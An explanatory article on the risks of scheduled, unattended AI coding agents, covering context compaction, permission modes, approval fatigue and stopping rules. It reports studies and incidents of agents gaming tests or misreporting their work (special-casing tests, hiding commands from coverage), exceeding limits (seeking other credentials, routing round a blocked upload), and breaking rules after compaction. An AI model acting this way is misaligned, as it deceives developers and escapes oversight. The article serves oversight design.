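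*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven models across 1,323 simulated episodes. Each episode contained a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would violate it. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% on average and to 59% for the two worst models. The rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and zero when the summary kept it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which covered four domains, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases when compaction omitted the restrictions and in none when it preserved them.

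Chen also found that the failures depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules when working from its own summaries in the main experiment, but broke them in 53% of cases when working from a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Shorter summaries also led to more violations, which rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15. Chen deliberately chose aggressive settings, so these percentages may be higher than users of commercial tools would see.

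In Chen's test, violations did not increase when the rules were in the system message, which many harnesses preserve during compaction, but rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message. A nightly agent's restrictions therefore belong in an instruction file that the harness loads into the system message, or in the stored prompt, which is sent again with every run, rather than in a remark in the conversation, which is much less reliable.

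When Wang and colleagues restated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already described deletion as the task. Keeping a separate list of restrictions worked better. A small model read only the user's messages, compiled the list and attached it to each summary. This method kept more than 90% of the restrictions.

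Bai and colleagues' agents worked for hours, with several compactions along the way, and a model that reviewed samples of their actions judged that 96% to 100% still served the goal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings above, because a summary that preserves the goal can still drop a restriction. Compaction is designed to let the task continue, so "upgrade outdated libraries" is likely to survive, while "but not the database library" may not. Bai and colleagues also used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, and these may write better summaries.

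### Drift without compaction

Agents sometimes break rules that are still in the context window. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on twelve coding requests in a row, repeating each experiment ten times. The harness loaded a rule from a file named AGENTS.md into the system message. In one experiment the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, but the code contained comments against this on security grounds. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the requests went on, and by the ninth request it did so in every repetition. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to the rule.

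GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted mainly towards security and privacy, so some of the violations arguably produced better code. But the models still broke an explicit instruction, and the developer might not have noticed. The study used small codebases and made the models choose between two options, and its authors are cautious about what caused the drift. Accumulated context seems to contribute, but its effect was less consistent than that of the comments.

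A fresh start would clear the earlier conversation but leave the comments in the repository, where the next run would read them again. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends watching the context closely when several agents contribute to one long task, so that one agent doesn't inherit another's drift.

Some breakdowns have causes other than a full window. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can reach 20 million tokens or more. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to the window filling up, so Huntley's remedy may prevent only some of the failures in long sessions.

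### Old tasks, duplicate work and wrong notes

A long conversation may also contain requests that no longer apply. If a developer asked the agent in March to prepare a release, the agent may find that request in the history during a check in April and start preparing the release again. OpenClaw's developers warned against this in their old heartbeat prompt. The sample prompt in their November documentation is only a request for changes that need attention, so users who want the warning have to add it themselves.

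Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for a closely related failure in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* In their simulated conversations, a user booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up, then returned 30 or 120 days after it and asked how to plan the evening. The agent could look up the date. In 42 of the 92 classifiable responses where it did, it still treated the appointment as upcoming. Across several versions of the test, the models' visible reasoning included a statement that the date had passed in 342 of 346 cases, yet in 120 of the final answers the models still treated the event as upcoming.

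The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 cases, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made it. None of the models made it when the software explicitly told them that the date had passed. The tests used synthetic Chinese conversations about everyday appointments, resumed by a user rather than a timer, but the remedy should carry over to code. The dependency check would be safer if a script first told the agent "the version 5 pull request was closed without merging on Tuesday", so that the agent didn't have to work this out from old messages.

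Fresh-start runs more often repeat finished work. The agent searches the code, misses an existing feature and writes it again, which Huntley calls the "Achilles' heel" of Ralph. Telling the agent to search thoroughly before it makes changes reduces the problem. Searching doesn't help when two runs start at nearly the same moment, because neither can find what the other hasn't yet saved. The two runs may also overwrite each other's notes. To prevent this, OpenClaw numbers each version of a job's scratch note so that the software can detect a conflicting update.

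Notes create a further risk because later runs tend to trust them. Huntley discovered only after a month that a specification for a new programming language defined the same keyword twice, for two opposing purposes. The loop had wasted a lot of time on this, although every run had followed its instructions. A human had approved that specification, but agents also write misleading records. In an example from AI Hero's *Tips for AI Coding with Ralph Wiggum*, a developer wanted tests for every command in a project. After three cycles, the agent reported that it had covered all the user-facing commands. It had decided that the internal ones didn't count and had set the coverage tool to ignore them, so a later run that consulted the tool would have seen nothing left to do.

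Hansen's feature list has the same weakness, because the agent that does the work also changes each feature's mark from failing to passing. If it marks a feature as passing by mistake, the next run moves on to another one. Huntley tells the agent that the plan "may be incorrect", has it compare the plan with the code, and often throws the plan away and generates a new one. That works because Huntley watches the plan closely, which nobody does when the agent runs unattended. An outsider who can edit such a file could also plant a false note.

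### Misjudging what is new

To report changes since the last check, an agent needs to know when that check took place. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model receives tokens but no direct information about elapsed time. Unless the harness adds the time, two consecutive messages in a shared session look the same whether they are five minutes or five days apart. In the paper's tests, models did no better than chance at saying which of two tasks would take them longer when the task that seemed harder wasn't the slower one.

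Timestamps only partly help an agent judge when to repeat a lookup. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user later asked a question that depended on it. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look again, given how much time had passed. Random guessing would score 50%. Models without timestamps scored about that, and no model with timestamps exceeded 65%. Some agents relied on outdated results, and others repeated lookups for facts that rarely change. The models tested are now more than a year old, but *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, still cites this result as evidence that access to the time isn't enough.

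An agent running a nightly check might rely on outdated results and assume that the pull request is still open because it was open yesterday. It might also make the opposite error, downloading and analysing every dependency again although nothing has changed. The second mistake only wastes money, so a prompt should probably tell the agent to check the state of anything it intends to act on, however recently it last looked.

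A fixed time window avoids the problem only while runs stay on schedule. One of OpenAI's sample automations summarises the last 24 hours of changes. In a single catch-up run after six missed days, a prompt like this would cover only the last day and silently omit the other five. If someone starts an extra run by hand, the same changes appear twice.

It is safer to save the identifier of the last change the agent examined and start the next run from there. Saving it after the work is finished is usually better, because a crash then makes the next run repeat some work rather than skip what was unfinished. This depends on the agent checking for an existing pull request before it opens another.

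## Which human checks disappear when nobody watches each run?

In the nightly dependency check, the agent had to find out for itself that a maintainer had refused version 5 of the database library. A developer at the keyboard would have told it. People do several small jobs like this in an attended session, mostly without thinking of them as safety checks. Unattended runs have substitutes for only some of these jobs.

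| What a person does in an attended session | What an unattended run has instead |
|---|---|
| Writes the next prompt after reading the last reply | The same stored prompt, whatever happened last time |
| Approves or refuses risky actions | Permissions chosen in advance, a sandbox, or a second model that reviews actions |
| Answers the agent's questions | Usually nothing, so the agent guesses, stops or reports |
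| Notices odd behaviour | A record of the run, if someone opens it later |
| Interrupts | In some tools, a limit on repeated blocked actions |
| Reads the result | A message, inbox entry or pull request, often after filtering |

Writing the next prompt is also a human check, because someone who types "now update the tests" has usually seen the previous step and wants the work to continue. A stored prompt is no evidence of either. Anthropic draws this distinction in its November 2026 documentation for cloud tasks. The agent receives the stored prompt as its assignment, but the prompt doesn't count as live user input, so it can't serve as consent for anything the agent does during the run.

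### Approving actions in advance

Codex automations use the "never" approval policy wherever the organisation allows it, according to OpenAI's documentation of May 2026. Under this policy, Codex never asks for approval before acting. The sandbox setting still determines which actions succeed. In "workspace-write", actions that need network access or change files outside the project fail, while in "full access" they go ahead. If administrators have forbidden "never", the automation follows the approval behaviour of the mode the user selected.

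Suppose the nightly check has to download a new library version. During the day, Codex would ask for network access and the developer would click yes. At night the download fails, unless the developer has written a rule that lets this command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can answer such requests for the developer. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer works only when Codex makes requests, and under the "never" setting it has nothing to review.

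In May 2026, when its cloud runs still had no approval prompts, Anthropic told users to limit the agent through the repositories, network access and connectors (links to outside services such as Slack) they gave it. By November, new cloud sessions normally started in auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The user still gets a prompt for some actions, such as those the user has set a rule to be asked about, and when the classifier keeps blocking the agent. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put that threshold at three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When a prompt appears, the cloud run waits until someone opens it and answers. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it can't ask, so the harness ends the process instead, according to Anthropic's *How we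 built Claude Code auto mode*.

On the user's own computer, a /loop job has the same permissions as the session it runs in, while each desktop task has its own permission mode. A desktop run that reaches an approval prompt stalls until someone finds the session and responds. To avoid this, Anthropic suggested in November that users run each new task once by hand and choose "always allow" at every prompt.

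A developer who approves commands before scheduled overnight runs can't know what those runs will involve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If the developer approves the command on Monday and somebody changes the script on Thursday, the approval still covers the changed script.

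Refusing an action doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pursuing the same end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do, but in an unattended run there would have been nobody to ask.

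The people who publish loop designs seem to recognise the problem. Macedo found human approval in 36% of the fifty designs, mostly before destructive or financial actions, or ones that affected live systems or outside parties. But most of those loops are started by hand, so someone is probably nearby to approve. When a timer starts a loop at 2 a.m., there may be nobody around to do so.

### Questions nobody can answer

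Agents also stop on their own to ask for help. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A model sorted the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The agent stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%.

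The permission mode determines what happens when an agent asks a question overnight. According to Anthropic, no mode in Claude Code automatically approves the agent's question tool, so the question normally goes to a person. In dontAsk mode, the harness blocks the call and the agent has to continue without an answer.

Suppose the nightly check finds that a new version of an image library requires a newer version of Python than the project uses. During the day, the agent would ask whether to upgrade Python too. At night it can guess, stop, or leave the library alone and describe the choice in its report.

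Anthropic's internal incident log contains several bad guesses by agents. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent ran into a login error and, instead of asking for access, searched the computer's settings for other credentials. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these agents were running on a schedule, but they guessed when a question would have helped.

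An agent that stops to ask a question avoids a bad guess but can block later runs. The desktop app skips a scheduled run if the task's previous run is still in progress. If an hourly task stops at 1 a.m. to wait for an answer, the app may therefore skip every later run until morning.

Reporting is usually better when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. The agent can leave the image library alone, finish the other upgrades and describe the Python problem in its summary. For small, reversible choices, such as the name of a new test file, guessing and recording the assumption makes more sense. The stored prompt can state this rule, but the agent still has to judge which choices are reversible, and the developer who wanted to delete "old branches" may have meant only the local copies.

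### Results the owner never sees

A check that runs every 30 minutes produces 48 results a day. Nearly all of them may show that nothing needs attention, and a person who received every one would soon stop reading them. It therefore makes sense for the agent to filter the results, but the agent then also takes over the person's job of deciding which ones matter.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose chat window didn't display the heartbeat prompt, the commands the agent ran or the output it read. The software also suppressed "HEARTBEAT_OK" replies, so an agent could read fifty emails, conclude that none was important, and leave no visible sign of having done so. The text it had read stayed in its conversation, however, which matters if some of that text came from an attacker.

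According to OpenClaw's November documentation, the newer "NO_REPLY" response and the "no_change" outcome also keep uneventful results from reaching the owner. Execution errors still count as failures, and OpenClaw keeps a history of runs. Codex archives runs without findings, but users can set its Triage inbox to show every run. In both tools, someone who suspects a problem can review past runs, but they have to think to do so.

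A filter like this can fail by reporting something trivial or by staying silent about something important. A trivial report annoys the owner, who then tightens the prompt, but a missed problem looks the same to them as a quiet day. Because the owner gets much more feedback about false alarms than about missed problems, their changes to the prompt will tend to make the agent quieter. One remedy is to read a few randomly chosen silent runs each week.

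Status labels can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's cloud tasks show "Succeeded" if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, even if the agent didn't do the work. Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished tasks appear only in the full record of the run. If the dependency check lost access to the server that lists new versions, the history could show "Succeeded" for thirty nights even though the agent had checked nothing.

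Colleagues may also miss warning signs, because whatever a cloud task does through the user's accounts appears under the user's name, including code changes, pull requests and Slack messages. A colleague who receives an odd review comment at 3 a.m. may assume that the user wrote it, or at least read it first.

### How much were the approvals worth?

Users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026 (an earlier figure was 93%). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently will object when they have something substantial to read.

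Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

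If these results held for ordinary developers, a person at the keyboard would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. Without that person, the other 14 would run too. The real difference may be larger, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less reason to care about the damage. Anthropic was also making the case for its classifier, which blocked far more of the same commands. But the drop over the session fits what other researchers have reported about approval fatigue.

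Many users had already stopped approving each command. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In the study of 290 reports of mishandled files, inadequate user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with some overlap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial tools show the raw command on a single line. Even an attentive user may therefore not know what they are approving. Repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, according to the practitioners' study.

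Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a human can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer starts approving without looking. This result comes from modelling rather than a study of real reviewers, but it suggests a problem with letting scheduled runs pause for approval. A developer with several stalled runs would face all the prompts at once in the morning, with little memory of what each task was for. The common alternative is an automated reviewer, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial tools often offer only a version that users have little or no control over.

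Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic has since extended this default to interactive terminal sessions generally. These users lose few approval prompts when they schedule a run, because they no longer see many in attended sessions.

### Watching is different from approving

Research on other kinds of automation had found similar weaknesses decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people to watch for rare faults, which they do badly. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later studies in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010)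 and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't cure it. A developer who answers permission prompts while writing something else is in much the same position.

So posting somebody to watch the dependency check all night would probably achieve little, but a person who is nearby doing other work may still help. Anthropic's autonomy study found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that good oversight means "being in a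 position to intervene when it matters".

That conclusion supports automatic approval in an attended session, but gives less support for it in an unattended run at 3 a.m. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Nobody can step in for either reason during a scheduled run, so the agent may spend an hour on a mistaken assumption that the developer could have corrected in one sentence.

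Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in an agent session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions is a rough measure of how much help the agents needed. Newer models probably need less, but nobody is there to help during an unattended run.

The study's Claude Code data, like Anthropic's later study, covered only interactive sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so these data show little about how scheduled coding runs turn out. The autonomy study also included some scheduled work in a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. A model rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. System monitoring during heartbeat checks scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest, but only 1.1 for risk. Deploying fixes to live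 web applications scored 3.6 for risk. The heartbeat checks in this sample therefore mostly observed systems rather than changing them, so they show little about an agent that edits and uploads code.

### Reviewing the pull request instead

Many developers accept the loss of these checks because they plan to review the finished work. They argue that the agent can try whatever it likes on a separate branch, as long as a person reads the pull request before it reaches the main code. The reviewer sees the whole change with its test results, instead of approving dozens of commands out of context, and can easily reject it. At Nuro, which Anthropic cites as a customer, research agents run overnight in auto mode and return pull requests for engineers to review by morning. Anthropic similarly lets an agent in auto mode edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because developers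 can review those edits through version control.

This argument is strong for work whose only effect is a proposed change to the code. The dependency check nearly fits that description if it stays on its own branch. If an upgrade is bad, the developer closes the pull request and loses some tokens and a few minutes of reading.

Other effects happen before anyone can review them. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Neither action would necessarily appear in a pull request, which shows only changes to files. Colleagues may also read an agent's comment before anyone checks it, and deleting the comment afterward doesn't undo that. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his coding, but when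 the agent reviews other people's pull requests on his behalf, he switches to interactive mode and checks each review himself.

Default settings can create side effects the user didn't plan for. According to Anthropic's November documentation, a new cloud task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes them, and the agent can use them to write as well as read. A check that only needs the code repository may therefore be able to post in Slack or change tickets. In Codex, an automation can work directly in the developer's own copy of the project, where it may alter files the developer is still editing. OpenAI recommends a separate working copy to prevent this.

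The requirement to open a pull request may be weaker than it looks. In May, Anthropic's cloud runs could push only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the user changed a setting for that repository. By November those branches were only the default, and a stored prompt could direct the agent to another one. Anthropic now refers users who want to enforce a restriction to GitHub's branch protection rules. But on Anthropic's servers the agent works with the user's GitHub access, so a rule that the user can bypass doesn't stop the agent either. An administrator who requires review for everyone else may therefore have left their own nightly task exempt.

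Even when all the work goes through a pull request, someone has to find time to review it, and that person hasn't seen how the work was done. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left more of the decisions to the system understood the situation less well, and this was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. A developer who opens an overnight pull request has a similar handicap, and has to work out from the finished code which alternatives the agent considered and why it rejected them.

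The amount of code to review is also growing. Team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, and Macedo argues that review becomes a tighter bottleneck as loops speed up the writing. If a developer has five nightly tasks that each open one pull request, and a careful review takes 20 minutes, they face an hour and 40 minutes of review every morning before any other work. Accepting pull requests could then become as automatic as clicking through permission prompts. None of the studies above measured how carefully people review code that agents wrote overnight, so it is unclear how soon this could happen. Developers can limit scheduled work to what they have time to read, as Dex's team does by merging one small improvement each morning.

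## What happens when a run finds nothing to do or cannot finish?

On most nights, the dependency check has nothing to do because the libraries are up to date or the maintainer has already refused the only new version. The correct result is a no-op, a run that concludes that nothing needs doing and changes nothing. On other nights, the agent can't complete the task, for example because an upgrade breaks a test and nothing it tries fixes the problem. A developer at the keyboard would move on in the first case and ask a colleague in the second. An unattended agent has to recognise both situations by itself. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it often keeps working when it should stop.

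### Leaving correct code alone

A stored prompt such as "find the problems in this code and fix them" implies that there are problems. Anthropic's built-in maintenance prompt for Claude Code has a similar effect on a project with little activity, because it ends with instructions to look for bugs and simplify the code.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can leave working code alone. They took 200 real bug reports from Python projects, applied the developers' fix to each project, and gave agents the report as if the bug were still there. Agents could add tests or documentation, but any change to executable code counted as a failure. The agents failed in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that sorts bug reports on a timer would often face this situation, because duplicates can account for up to 49% of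 reports.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models correctly left the code alone. The table shows the share of cases for two of them.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

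With the last two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 noticed about equally often that the bug was already fixed, in 79.5% and 81.0% of cases. But it left the code alone much more often when told that making no change was acceptable. More reasoning effort had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

The better prompt also made the models more likely to skip necessary changes. In 150 further cases, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect fix, so the code still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left it alone in 71% of these cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81% with the prompt that permitted leaving the code unchanged. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. On a schedule, such a run would look the same as one that had nothing to fix.

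These models date from the spring, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had Claude Code review pull requests with no human present, using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Five of the pull requests were correct. When agents were asked to fix any problems these five introduced, they edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Other agents were asked to fix only what an external checker had reported. The checker found nothing to act on in the five correct pull requests, and these agents made no code edits.

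Five pull requests are a small sample, and the agents couldn't compile code or run tests, which might have given them evidence that the code worked. Wynter's company also sells the checker, but the result probably doesn't depend on that product. An agent with a list of findings can tell it is done when the list is empty, while an agent that has to look for problems itself has no sign as clear.

Agents don't seem to over-edit nearly as much when there is a real bug. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undoing each block of changes in turn to see whether the tests still passed. In the larger of their two sets of tasks, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 14% of the developers'. Under a stricter measure, the agents did slightly worse than the developers. Over-editing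 therefore seems to be worst when no edit is needed, as is usual in a frequent check. The unnecessary blocks also carried risk, since 89% of those tested changed how the program behaved.

An outdated instruction file can also create work. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs to match an AGENTS.md file that no longer described the project. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never made such rewrites, and Codex stopped making them after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the existing code. Scheduled agents may be especially prone to this problem because they can keep reading the same file for months while the project changes.

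*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave agents with persistent memory no task. Over 18 runs, the agents kept busy in ways characteristic of each model rather than exploring at random, and none asked for more capabilities. These agents weren't maintaining software and their models are now old, so this is weak evidence about idle coding agents. But it suggests that switching models could change what a vaguely worded schedule produces.

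### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule is the condition under which a run, or a series of runs, ends. "Stop when the pull request merges" is a clear rule, but it doesn't cover a pull request that never merges. Macedo therefore recommends naming every way the work can end, including the unsuccessful ones. The table applies Macedo's five end states to the dependency check, with a sensible response to each.

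| End state | What happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The upgrade works and the pull request is open | A person reviews it |
| No-op | There is no new version to propose | The next run starts as scheduled |
| Blocked | The server that lists new versions rejects the login | A person restores access |
| Stalled | Several attempts have ended in the same test failure | The agent stops and lists what it tried |
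| Exhausted | The agent has reached its limit on attempts, time or money | The agent reports the unfinished work |

Macedo's most important rule is that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success. Otherwise, a developer who reads only the status in the morning will assume the work is done.

A limit on the number of tries in one run doesn't limit the total across scheduled runs. Anthropic gives the example of telling Claude Code to raise a web page's quality score to 90 and "stop after 5 tries". Each time the agent tries to finish, a second model checks whether it has reached the goal and, if not, sends it back to work until the tries run out. But if a nightly schedule starts this task, the agent gets five new tries every night, or 150 in 30 days if the goal is impossible. To prevent this, a run that stalls has to leave a record that the next run reads, or switch off the schedule.

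Software can detect some stalls by looking for repetition. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built a program that watches for signs such as repeated failing commands and sends the agent a reminder or advice. They tested it in 1,350 attempts to fix 90 bugs. Agents that had followed an unproductive strategy for several steps changed their approach after 62% to 91% of the justified interventions, depending on the setup. Short reminders worked best overall. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help, so a stall detector may be more useful for ending a run than for rescuing it.

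More attempts help with some long tasks. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 programming tasks, each based on at least two and a half months of development or research. The best combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 17% of the tasks without an outer loop to continue the work and 25% with one. Whichever loop they used, the agents also broke code that had previously worked. Newer models would probably do better, but anyone who schedules work on this scale should expect many runs to end without finishing it.

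A stopping rule also depends on how the agent checks whether it has succeeded. Macedo ranked these checks in five levels, from most to least reliable, and classified fifty published loops by the main check each one uses.

| Level | Kind of check | Share of the fifty loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic: a program returns a definite pass or fail | 50% |
| 2 | Rule: the text or code must satisfy a fixed requirement, such as a style rule | 20% |
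| 3 | Delayed evidence, such as the results of a deployment or a customer's response | 6% |
| 4 | Another model's judgment | 22% |
| 5 | A person's judgment | 2% |

70% of the loops rely mainly on levels 1 and 2, which can run immediately and without a person. Macedo also found that 74% name their end states, but only 32% use persistent memory and only 22% start without a person. The people who wrote these loops had evidently thought more about how to recognise finished work than about running without a person.

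Macedo classified the loops alone, took them all from one public catalogue, and didn't run any of them. The figures therefore describe what people wrote down and don't show whether the agents stopped when they should have. A loop with five named end states can still keep running if the model misjudges which one it has reached.

A level 1 check is also only as reliable as the test behind it, and a coding agent can often change that test.

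### Passing the test without solving the problem

Suppose an agent has instructions to fix failing tests, and one test now fails because a new library version rounds prices differently. The agent can correct the code, but it can also change the price the test expects, or add a special case that returns the expected price for the test's exact input. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the first shortcut "test-oracle tampering", which also includes skipping tests, and the second "visible-test overfitting". If the test itself is wrong, correct code will fail it, and an agent that has to continue until the tests pass can only cheat or run out of attempts.

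ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures how agents behave in this situation. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent that passes them all must have broken a rule. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea with newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to ignore punctuation when recognising palindromes, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

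| Model | Attempts with cheating | Of these, edited the test file | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts involved editing the test file, so making the tests read-only would not have prevented most of the cheating. In the other 440, the agent changed its own solution, which looks like ordinary work in a pull request. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, wrote a correct search algorithm, added a line that returned the wrong answer one test required, and reported that all tests had passed.

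The effect of pressure on cheating is less clear. Among the three models that cheated in the original experiment, telling the agent that it had repeatedly failed raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening to shut it down had no effect. But Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the results. Their planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, found no statistically significant effect after correction. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that stressful wording made little difference to cheating in word games and puzzles, but that making the games harder led most models to cheat more. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar tendency across twenty coding tasks, with more models trying to cheat on the harder ones.

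These results suggest that agents cheat mainly because they can't find an honest solution, and that threats matter less. A timer can repeatedly put an agent in that position without anyone intending it. If a test is impossible to pass, the pull request loop from the first example prompts the agent up to 96 times in one night to fix it. None of these experiments used a timer, so we don't know whether a night of real failures has the same effect as a sentence about repeated failure.

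Telling an agent that code will be accepted if it passes the tests can also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and instructions not to cheat. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Ozer and Nti's agents all received a similar sentence, which may partly explain their high rates of cheating. An agent can learn much the same thing from a loop that ends as soon as the tests pass.

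Whether runs share a session or start fresh also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid showed some agents a teammate's accepted cheat, then gave them a new problem in the same conversation. 70% of them cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't seen the cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39% against 32%. Roth and colleagues also found that an agent with memory of its earlier games almost always cheated again after cheating once. A developer who discovers a tampered test should therefore probably start a new session as well as restore the test. If the test isn't restored, the next agent would see it pass and have no reason to look further.

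Giving the agent more time doesn't reliably solve the problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. This gap persisted as the agents made more attempts, and in several setups it grew. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap also includes honest but incomplete work, so it overstates deliberate cheating. In either case, though, someone checking the results in the morning would see a full set of passing tests.

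An agent can pass other kinds of check by removing the thing being checked. In Wynter's main experiment, Fable 5.1 worked alone on pull requests with planted defects. In 44 of 125 runs, it removed the defects but also part of the new feature, usually by deleting a file. This never happened when Fable 5.1 worked with the external checker, which warned it when such a file disappeared. With the checker's warning switched off, it happened in 17 runs.

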